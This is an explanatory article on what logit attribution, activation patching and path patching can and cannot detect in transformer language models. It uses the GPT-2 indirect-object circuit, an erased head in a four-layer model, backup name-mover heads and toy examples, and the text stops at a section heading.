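# What logit attribution, activation patching and path patching cannot detect

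## The three methods and the quantity each one measures

Logit attribution, activation patching and path patching are techniques for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and uses one of the methods to score the parts of the network one by one. Parts with large scores become candidates for an explanation. Researchers call a set of parts that together carry out a behaviour a circuit.

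Each of these scores estimates one specific causal quantity, not importance in general. A part of the model can matter a great deal even when that quantity is small or zero, so what a method misses depends on how researchers define its score. Understanding those definitions requires knowing how a language model is built.

### From prompt to prediction

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Each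 layer computes something from the stream's present contents and adds the result back in. The final vector at a position is therefore a plain sum,

z = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the token's embedding and each c is what one component added at that position.

The components that matter here are attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. At every position it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights a that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mix of values to the stream:

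aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ O

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and O is a final learned matrix that maps the mix back into the stream. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what it takes. An earlier component can influence a head through any of these inputs, which matters for path patching. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

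After the last layer the model normalises z. In the simpler of the two common versions it divides z by σ, the root mean square of its entries; the other version first subtracts the average entry. The unembedding matrix then supplies one vector u(w) for every token w in the vocabulary, and a dot product gives that token's score, or logit:

logit(w) = (z / σ) · u(w)

(The normalisation also has learned gains, which one can fold into u.) A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and researchers usually work with the logit difference between a right answer and a chosen wrong one:

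LD = (z / σ) · (u(right) − u(wrong))

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. It is almost linear in what the components add, whereas a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the rest of the model. It also cancels out components that promote both answers equally, such as those that make any name more likely. However, an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can also improve the logit difference by lowering the logit of a wrong answer the model had favoured, so they advise looking at the individual logits as well.

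### Logit attribution

Since z is a sum, the logit difference ought to split into one term per component. The obstacle is σ, which depends on all the components at once. Logit attribution removes the obstacle by freezing σ at the value it had in the ordinary run, so that dividing by it becomes multiplication by a constant. The share of a component c is then

LA(c) = (c / σ) · (u(right) − u(wrong))

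One run of the model on one prompt gives this number for every component. These shares and the embedding's share add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant if the normalisation has a learned offset. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same arithmetic can also calculate the contributions of single neurons inside an MLP block and the contribution a head draws from each earlier position.

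McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, worked out which causal quantity this is. Suppose one replaces c with some other vector c′ and holds every other component, and σ, exactly where they were. The logit difference then changes by

((c′ − c) / σ) · (u(right) − u(wrong))

Setting c′ to zero gives a change of −LA(c), so logit attribution measures the component's direct effect relative to a baseline in which the component adds nothing.

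Logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on the prediction. It counts only what the component adds at the last position, because a vector at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head before it can reach the prediction. A head that affects the prediction only through what it writes at earlier positions therefore scores zero. The method also measures each contribution against zero, so a component that adds the same vector on every prompt can score highly while carrying no information about the current prompt.

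### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and recomputes everything downstream. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the component carried information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats this for each component of interest.

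By convention the clean prompt produces the behaviour under study and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying can go in either direction. Write Y for the output measure, usually the logit difference, and "C ← corrupted" for overwriting component C with its activation from the corrupted run. Then

noising effect of C = Y(clean) − Y(clean; C ← corrupted)

denoising effect of C = Y(corrupted; C ← clean) − Y(corrupted)

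Noising tests whether C's clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore it. The two results can differ. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to an interaction between C and the rest of the model in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They also report that noising is the current default for measuring the importance of components.

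In both directions, downstream components can respond to the patch, so the score is a total effect, which includes both what C adds to the answer directly and what C causes later components to add. The score measures the effect of the difference between the two prompts. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences that state where something is. A component that responds only to those shared features has nearly the same activation in both runs, so swapping one activation for the other changes almost nothing. Researchers want this because it excludes the machinery that every such sentence uses, but it also means that such a component scores near zero however heavily the model relies on it.

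Ablation is closely related to activation patching. The experimenter replaces the activation with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. This also measures a total effect, relative to a baseline that depends on the replacement.

### Path patching

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary activation patching cannot distinguish between two ways a component A can affect the output. A may act only through a later component B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels it. Patching cannot separate these cases because the change to A spreads to everything after it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen paths.

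Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method. Their version has a sender (one attention head), one or more receivers, and a set of frozen components, and it takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted activation and every other attention head frozen at its clean one. Let MLP blocks and normalisations recompute. Record what arrives at the receivers.
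4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the receivers set to what step 3 recorded, and let everything after them recompute.

The effect of the path from sender S to receivers R is the resulting drop in the output measure:

path effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean; R ← value from step 3)

A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, so path patching can test which of these inputs carries one head's effect on another. It can also be the final residual stream, in which case Wang and colleagues call the result the sender's direct effect on the logits. This is close to what logit attribution measures, but the baseline is the corrupted prompt rather than zero, and the change can also travel through later MLP blocks because they are recomputed. Two studies can therefore report different quantities as a head's "direct effect". What to freeze is also a choice. In *Causal Abstraction*,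 Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) restate the procedure with the same three roles and note that simpler experiments freeze nothing.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum. If every route gets its own copy of the input x, the output is

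f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, we feed the corrupted prompt into x₃ and the clean prompt into the other three copies. If the claim is right, the final output does not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the size of the change over many pairs of prompts, divide it by the change when all the copies receive the corrupted prompt, and subtract the ratio from one. They call the result the proportion explained. It is 100 per cent when the output never changes, and it can fall below zero.

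Path patching measures a path-specific effect, a quantity from Judea Pearl's causal statistics. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the method similarly, as an intervention on one path that leaves the rest of the network alone. The number of paths doubles with each layer that adds to the running sum, so a model with twelve attention layers and twelve MLP blocks has about 17 million paths at a single position, even without splitting the attention layers into heads. Nobody tests them all, so the experimenter has to specify the paths beforehand, and the result applies only to those paths.

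### Direct, indirect and total effect

A small example with made-up numbers shows how the quantities differ. Component A adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component B takes A's output as input and adds half of that amount. The total logit difference is therefore 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

In the clean run, A is 2, B is 1 and the output is 3. Setting A to its corrupted value, 0, while holding B at 1 lowers the output to 1, so A's direct effect is 2. Keeping A at 2 but giving B the value it would have if A were 0 lowers the output to 2, so A's indirect effect is 1. Setting A to 0 and letting B change in response lowers the output to 0, so A's total effect is 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because everything in the example is linear, but they don't necessarily do so in a real transformer.

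Patching B alone lowers the output from 3 to 2, so B's total effect is 1. The total effects of A and B sum to 4, although the output changed by only 3, because one unit of the output travels from A through B and counts in both scores. Patching scores, including those in a bar chart, therefore can't be read as shares of a whole.

Two more components show where the methods differ. P is upstream of A and sets its value, but adds nothing directly to the answer. K adds 5 on both prompts. The output is now 8 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, still a change of 3.

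| Component | What it does | Logit attribution | Total effect by activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | sets A's value, adds nothing to the output | 0 | 3 |
| A | adds 2 (clean) or 0 (corrupted) | 2 | 3 |
| B | adds half of A | 1 | 1 |
| K | adds 5 on both prompts | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | 8 | 7 |

The logit attributions sum exactly to the clean output, but P's attribution is zero even though the whole behaviour depends on it. Activation patching attributes the full effect to P and none to K, and its scores sum to more than twice the change in the output. Path patching can recover the routes and their contributions (2 along P → A → output, 1 along P → A → B → output), but only if someone tests those two routes.

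The same patch can measure an indirect effect or a total effect, depending on what is treated as the cause. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought direct and indirect effects into the study of language models from a branch of statistics in which the cause is a treatment and a mediator lies between the treatment and the outcome. In that usage, the cause is the change of prompt, the total effect is the whole difference between the two outputs, and a patch on A measures the *indirect* effect of the prompt through A. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause, so the same patch measures the *total* effect of A. The terms below follow McGrath and colleagues.

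### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about the failures of these methods comes from studying indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2026 Vaidvanathan and colleagues still described the IOI circuit as the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour and the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model.

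Wang and colleagues, who published that circuit, generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and nothing in the sentence indicated an answer. Working backwards from the output, they first used path patching from each head to the logits to find the heads that write the answer. They then patched paths to the queries of those heads to find the heads that influence those queries, and further rounds led back to the early layers. Each score was an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. The labels below give layer and head, both counted from zero.

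The computation begins at the word after the first "John", where the previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0, and less sharply 0.10) attend back to the first one. From there, the induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, and less sharply 5.8 and 5.9) attend to the word after the first "John", which they find using the previous-token heads' record. Induction heads are common in language models. On text of the form A B … A, they attend to B and usually help predict that B comes next. In this circuit, their output instead signals that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before, as the duplicate-token heads' output does.

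The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, John) attend from the last word of the prompt mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They write into the queries of the name mover heads, which reduces those heads' attention to "John". The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through these heads' value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to a name and lower its logit, which reduces the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the penalty for confident errors in training. The other eight of the 26 heads are backup heads, which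 do little for the task until someone removes the name movers.

The signal passed between these groups carries both the position and the identity of the repeated name, but the circuit depends more on the position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with versions from altered sentences, in which the name's identity, its position, or both were wrong. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where 1 stands for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one. With both reversed, it fell to −3.16, and the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

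In the circuit, the name movers write the answer at the last position, where logit attribution detects them. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads act at earlier positions, so logit attribution gives that activity a score of exactly zero, even though the name movers could not select the right name without it.

### Structural and practical limits

Some errors in these scores come from practical limits, and more data, a better metric or more computing power can fix them. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model with activations from 15 other prompts, individual replacements gave widely scattered results, but their average removed the layer's direct effect as intended. Using more replacements reduces the scatter. A metric such as accuracy can hide a component that never changes the answer by itself, and switching to the logit difference reveals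 it. Patching every component of a large model is slow, so researchers turn to approximations that miss some effects. A larger computing budget makes these approximations unnecessary.

A structural limit follows from the quantity a method measures, and neural networks make such limits unusually easy to distinguish. An epidemiologist seldom knows all the causes at work and can never rerun a patient. McGrath and colleagues point out that with a neural network the researcher knows the causal model down to the last parameter and can intervene at will, and Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about measuring and manipulating every variable with perfect precision. We can therefore imagine an ideal experiment, with unlimited prompts, exact arithmetic and no bugs in the code, and ask what the method would still get wrong. In that experiment, P's logit attribution would still be zero, and the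 total effects of A and B would still sum to 4. Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace a structural limit of activation patching to the architecture. They note that the residual stream carries information around every component, so the effect of a patch always combines downstream with information from the other prompt, and the score depends on how the two combine.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components patching can detect. Component K scores zero because its output is the same on both prompts. A different pair of prompts, on which K's output varied, would reveal it, but the scores would then measure the effect of a different change, and any component whose output stayed constant across the new pair would score zero instead. Two prompts with nothing in common would leave no component out for this reason, but the scores would mix the circuit under study with everything else the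 model does to a sentence.

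## A head whose output later heads erase

A component's logit attribution makes sense only if its output is still in the residual stream when the model makes its prediction. Components can only add to the stream, but a later one can cancel an earlier one's output by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components do this to free up space, because heads and neurons together have far more output dimensions than the stream does.

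In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head whose output later heads erase. The head is L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, both counted from zero) in GELU-4L, a small transformer that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The model has four layers, with eight attention heads in each, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

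### Following the output through the model

To measure how much of a vector b remains in another vector a, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. If b is (2, 0) and a is (1.8, 5), the ratio is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. In other words a contains nine tenths of b, and whatever a has in other directions makes no difference. A ratio of 0 means that a has nothing in b's direction, and a negative ratio means that a points against b.

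They took L0H2's output as b and the residual stream at successive points as a, and ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data. The median ratio was about 0 before the head wrote and about 1 just afterwards. It stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote against L0H2's direction. The median ratio for their summed output was −0.907, so together they removed about 90 per cent of what L0H2 had written. The amount removed varied widely, from 70 to 113 per cent in the middle half of cases.

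Those six heads might write a fixed vector that points the other way regardless of L0H2's output. To rule this out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads and left it in place for the rest of the model. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the erasing heads' median ratios moved close to zero. About 85 per cent of the erasure in that layer therefore depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. Even with this subtraction, the ratio dropped after layer 2, which suggests that later components also remove some of the output.

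Nobody has established what L0H2 does for the model before layer 2. In an earlier post with the same title, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, the same researchers note that L0H2 resembles a head that carries information about position. They also believe the strength of the erasure depends more on position in the text than on the text itself.

### High scores for a cancelled write

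The erasing heads write the negative of L0H2's output, so their logit attributions should match L0H2's with the opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues checked this on 30 samples of training data, using the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position, which gave roughly 30,000 comparisons. The erasing heads' attributions had a correlation of −0.70 with L0H2's. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads removed about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution to the logits. The projection ratio gave a higher figure, 90 per cent, but it measures erasure along L0H2's own direction. The slope measures effects along the direction between two answer tokens, and the erasing heads can also change the logits by writing in directions unrelated to L0H2.

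The correlation is this strong only because they first isolated the part of the erasers' output that depends on L0H2, by taking the difference between runs with and without L0H2 in the erasers' value inputs. The earlier post used the erasers' full output and found a correlation of only −0.16, presumably because these heads do much else besides erasing. An ordinary table of logit attributions contains only the full outputs, so it would show a layer 0 head that seems to promote the answer and several layer 2 heads with mixed scores, and a reader would have little reason to connect them.

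Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts to show how misleading L0H2's score can be. They searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors align with its output, chose four of them, and wrote a prompt for each that made the token the model's top prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
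| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| the start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, logit attribution gives L0H2 a substantial share of the logit difference. To favour "bottom" over "top" for a good reason, a head would have to use the sentence's earlier mention of the top. Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its score hardly changed. They repeated the test on the four other heads with the highest attributions for each prompt, and those scores changed drastically, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

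This test shows that L0H2's score doesn't depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show that later heads cancel the output. A head that wrote the same vector everywhere, and that no later head erased, would give the same result, and its effect on the logits would be real. The evidence for cancellation comes from the projection ratios and the correlation. The prompts were chosen to make the score fail, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails on ordinary text.

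Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers. This helps with constant writes because the sign of the score depends on which answer is right. If L0H2 always pushes towards "bottom" and against "top", it gets a positive score when "bottom" is right and an equal negative score when "top" is right, so the average over both kinds of prompt is near zero. This only works if each answer is right in some prompts and wrong in others. For a behaviour such as capitalising the last word of a church's name, the capitalised token is always right, so averaging would not remove the score from a constant push towards it.

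### Two errors with one cause

Suppose we remove a component c completely and let every later component respond. The resulting drop in the logit difference has two parts:

total(c) = LA(c) + I(c)

LA(c) is the logit attribution, c's own output projected onto the answers. I(c) is everything that later parts of the model add or subtract because of c. Logit attribution leaves I(c) out of the total, and how it goes wrong depends on the size and sign of I(c).

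For L0H2, I(c) is negative and cancels much of the direct term. If the head's logit attribution is s, the erasing heads in layer 2 contribute about −0.61s in response, so the net contribution through these two routes is about 0.39s. With perfect erasure the net contribution would be zero, but the head's logit attribution would still be s. The method also gives the erasing heads negative scores, as if they worked against the answer, when they are only removing output that is no longer needed. The scores still sum to the correct logit difference, so checking the sum can't reveal the problem.

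The opposite error occurs when LA(c) is close to zero and I(c) is large. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are an example. They write at the last position, where logit attribution could in principle give them a score, but they affect the output by changing the name movers' queries. A vector can change those queries a lot while being almost perpendicular to u(Mary) − u(John), which makes its logit attribution almost zero. When Wang and colleagues patched each head's path to the logits, the S-inhibition heads were not among the few with large effects, although reversing their signal is enough to make GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

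*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), a study of small transformers trained to sort numbers, contains a tidier example. In 12 of its two-layer models, the first MLP block uses the output of the first attention layer, and the second layer uses the output of that MLP block. These outputs stay in the residual stream to the end, but the models could still sort when the experimenters subtracted both outputs just before the final normalisation. The final prediction needed only the embedding and the second layer's output. Any logit attribution for the first layer would therefore measure a direct contribution that the prediction doesn't need, although the sorting depends on that layer. Five other models failed the test, in at least two cases because the second attention layer also used other parts of the stream.

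### What patching would find at L0H2

Janiak and colleagues advise researchers to use activation patching alongside logit attribution. They don't report a full set of patching results for L0H2, but we can use the arithmetic above to predict what several versions of patching would give. The table below lists these predictions, which ignore changes in σ and take 0.61 as the erased share.

| Intervention on L0H2 | Expected drop in the logit difference |
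|---|---|
| none (logit attribution) | s |
| swap in its activation from another prompt of the same length | about 0 |
| set its output to zero and recompute everything | 0.39s, plus effects through other components |
| set only its direct path to the output to zero, erasers frozen | s |
| set only its route into the erasers' values to zero | −0.61s |

L0H2's output hardly depends on the text, so patching it between prompts replaces a vector with nearly the same vector and has almost no effect. This correctly shows that the head carries little information about the prompt. But the score would be near zero whether or not later heads erased the output, and even if layer 1 relied heavily on L0H2 for positional information. Patching between prompts of equal length therefore corrects the false impression that L0H2 promotes "bottom", but it detects neither the head's write nor the erasure.

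Setting the head's output to zero and recomputing everything downstream avoids that problem. With nothing to erase, the erasing heads stop writing the negative, so the logits change only by the part that would have survived. This is a fair estimate of the net effect, but a small change could equally come from a head that writes very little.

Freezing the erasing heads brings back the original error. They still write −0.61s to cancel a vector that is no longer there, so the logit difference drops by the full s. Logit attribution gives the same number because it also assumes that all other components stay fixed, so this experiment cannot independently confirm the attribution. Only the last intervention exposes the erasure, and it requires someone to suspect these particular heads beforehand. Janiak and colleagues suspected them because they had used the projection ratio to track the output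 through the residual stream.

### Comparisons with patching in 2026

One head in a four-layer model shows that the error is possible, but Janiak and colleagues say they don't know how far it generalises. More recent work compares whole rankings of components in larger models.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared logit attribution with patching in reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model has a single output vector in place of the unembedding matrix, so projecting each component's output onto that vector is equivalent to logit attribution. Using pairs of better and worse answers, Nadaf compared the size of each layer's attribution with the effect of patching in its activation from the worse answer, for each of the 64 attention and MLP layers in two 8-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings,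 averaged −0.26 in one model (Skywork) and −0.03 in the other (ArmoRM). For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLP layers had the highest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but almost no patching effect, while the first MLP layer had a patching effect of 30.31.

These correlations rest on only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. The two methods also differed in scope, since attribution used only the final token, while patching replaced a layer's activations at every position. Patching the first layer this way replaces much of what distinguishes the two answers, so its huge effect is unsurprising.

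Nadaf explains the small effects of the late layers by redundancy, with parallel routes compensating when a late MLP layer changes. Redundancy can't fully explain the small effect of the last MLP layer, because only the final normalisation comes after it. A difference in baselines seems more likely. A layer that adds a similar amount to both answers would score high on attribution and low on patching, like component K in the earlier example. In every category Nadaf tabulated, the last MLP layer had one of the ten highest attributions for at least 192 of 200 pairs, as expected of a layer that writes much the same thing every time.

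A score computed from the logits can agree with patching much better if it includes indirect effects. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the unembedding vector u of the answer token and carry it backwards through the model, treating each layer as linear. At every layer this yields a new target vector, and the score of a component c is

score(c) = c · (u + g)

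where g represents what later layers would turn c into. With g = 0 this is plain logit attribution, apart from the normalisation. The attraction is speed. On long passages, Jantsch and colleagues needed 129 seconds for a job that took activation patching 5,371.

Jantsch and colleagues tested their method on the IOI task in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring all 1,024 attention heads with it and with exact activation patching. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Among heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always matched. Over all the heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads with negligible effects whose order is mostly noise. This is good evidence that the missing indirect term causes much of the disagreement between logit attribution and patching. However, the linear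 approximation discards interactions between components, and they expect it to do worse on circuits that depend on them. Their default settings also give the route through a head's values only half weight, so the method would probably register only part of the erasure of L0H2.

Jantsch and colleagues also say that their method structurally misses suppressive heads, such as the negative name movers, because it stops at the logits. A component can make an answer more probable by lowering the logits of its rivals, and a score for the answer's own logit doesn't include that effect. In one test on the IOI task, they removed everything and then restored components in order of score. The probability of the right name rose to more than 1.4 times its value in the intact model, then fell as they restored opposing components, which had ranked lower. Direct effects can reveal such heads, since Wang and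 colleagues found the negative name movers by their direct effect on the logit difference between two names. Using a single token as the target seems to be at least part of the problem.

Another negative result is less relevant to logit attribution than it looks. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) studies a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means predicting a formula that fits numerical data. The paper reports that direct logit attribution produces oversized circuits. Van Breda and Acar ranked components by this score, replaced all of them with averages, and restored them one at a time from the top. For the sine operator, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the circuit didn't work until almost the whole model was restored. Their own search method found a working circuit of 57 components.

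Van Breda and Acar, though, use "direct logit attribution" to mean the change in the logit after patching out one component. They don't project onto the unembedding, so their experiment tests a form of activation patching with one component at a time. It suggests that such scores are poor at picking out a set of components that work together. That conclusion needs some care, because a circuit that requires more than 50 components might show no improvement after 50 even with a perfect ranking. The need for nearly the whole model is stronger evidence for it.

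### An argument for attribution over patching

Most of these comparisons treat patching as the standard that attribution should match. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, argue that patching is the less reliable method for some questions. They gave language models a few worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", with one example that followed a different operator. That one example often misled the models. Jiao and colleagues concluded that early- and middle-layer heads take in the conflicting evidence, and late-layer heads then fail to resolve it correctly.

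Jiao and colleagues wanted to locate the late heads. Patching an early head with its activation from a prompt without the bad example prevents the conflict from arising, so the model recovers and the early head gets a high score even though it doesn't choose between the operators. They call this a systematic false positive. They used logit attribution instead because it measures what each head writes given the evidence that reached it. A head's score is how much its preference for the right operator over the wrong one falls when the bad example is present. Because the score is a difference between two prompts, a constant write such as L0H2's cancels out.

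The argument is sound for the question they asked, because a total effect can't distinguish a head that resolves a conflict from one that supplies it. But the early head does contribute to the mistake, so its score is a false positive only as an answer to that question. Attribution has a similar weakness, because a late head that accurately passes on a signal already distorted by an early head will also show a reduced preference for the right operator. Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. When they ablated the early heads, the scores of the top late heads fell by more than after random ablations.

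They report no patching run, so the two methods' false positives can't be compared directly. An indirect test is to ablate the late heads chosen by attribution. If those heads cause the mistakes, the model should become more accurate on prompts with a bad example. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the four models, ablating five of them improved accuracy by 10.33 per cent in relative terms. The gains were much smaller in the two largest models, between 1.58 and 1.94 per cent in Qwen3-4B and between 1.30 and 2.00 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, where the reported uncertainty was about 1.4 points. Ablating random heads lowered accuracy, by 4 to 5 per cent for ten heads, so attribution did select heads that differ from random ones. But these results give little support to the claim that it reliably finds the heads responsible for the mistake.

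*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also favours direct effects, on the grounds that they show a part's role in the network's algorithm most clearly. Its method splits the model's weights into small subcomponents and estimates the direct effect of one subcomponent on another, however many layers lie between them. A map of these effects in GELU-4L should include strong links from L0H2 to the six heads that erase its output, whereas logit attribution keeps only the links that end at the model's output.

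## Backup heads in GPT-2's name-prediction circuit

In GELU-4L, logit attribution gave a high score to a head whose output later heads erase. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, some heads score low in the intact model but supply much of the right answer when the name movers are removed.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues found these heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Most types of head in the circuit come in several copies, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. This should have disabled the circuit, since the name movers write its answer. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

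They then ran path patching from each head to the logits in the damaged model, as they had done to find the name movers. Heads that had previously made a small positive contribution were now the main contributors. Some of these were already in the circuit as S-inhibition heads. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2 per cent, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

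Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to the right name and copy it, as name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first mention of the repeated name and promotes that name, which is the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second mention. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to work without them.

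Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with zeros in place of averages, on prompts from a single template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28. They also calculated the heads' logit attributions before and after the removal:

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
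| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups restored 1.11 of the lost 2.52. The other heads, none of them labelled as backups, restored slightly more, 1.17. Wang and colleagues had already noticed one source of this second effect. Once the name movers are gone, the negative name movers oppose the answer less, and one of them, 10.7, begins to support it.

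When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the backups responded gradually. By the time the name movers were scaled to zero, the backups' outputs had grown only 15 per cent in length, but their direct contribution had roughly tripled. This suggests that the direction of their output changed more than its size.

Even accurate measurements of each head's individual effect don't predict the effect of removing the heads together. Removing the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as removing the name movers alone. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

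### A toy model of a dormant backup

A model with two components shows why the standard methods overlook a backup. The input x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The primary component A copies the input, and the backup C copies it only if A is silent:

A = x

C = x(1 − A)

output = A + C

On the clean prompt A is 1, C is 0 and the output is 1. On the corrupted prompt all three are 0. If we remove A by fixing it at 0, C becomes 1 on the clean prompt and the output is still 1. The scores are as follows:

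| Method | A | C | C once A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Path patching, direct route to the output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C scores zero on every test of the intact model because its activation is 0 on both prompts. Logit attribution projects that 0 onto the answer, and each form of patching replaces one 0 with another, as do zero and average ablation. More data would not help because these are the only two inputs.

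Noising also gives A a score of zero, because C switches on and compensates when A receives its corrupted value. A researcher who relied on noising alone would therefore conclude that neither component matters. Denoising detects A, because C stays at 0 when x is 0.

Path patching can expose C, but only when C is the receiver. If we corrupt A's output only where C reads it, C becomes 1 while A still adds 1 to the output, so the output rises from 1 to 2. The effect of this path is therefore −1, which cancels A's direct effect of 1 and explains why A's total effect is zero. But a researcher has to think to test this path, and could easily mistake the negative score for evidence that C works against the answer.

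Real backup heads are less extreme. In the intact GPT-2 small, head 10.6 at the last word puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name and directly adds 0.07 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, it added 0.21. The standard methods would give such a head a small score, so a researcher would have no reason to single it out from the many others with small scores.

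### Preemption and overdetermination

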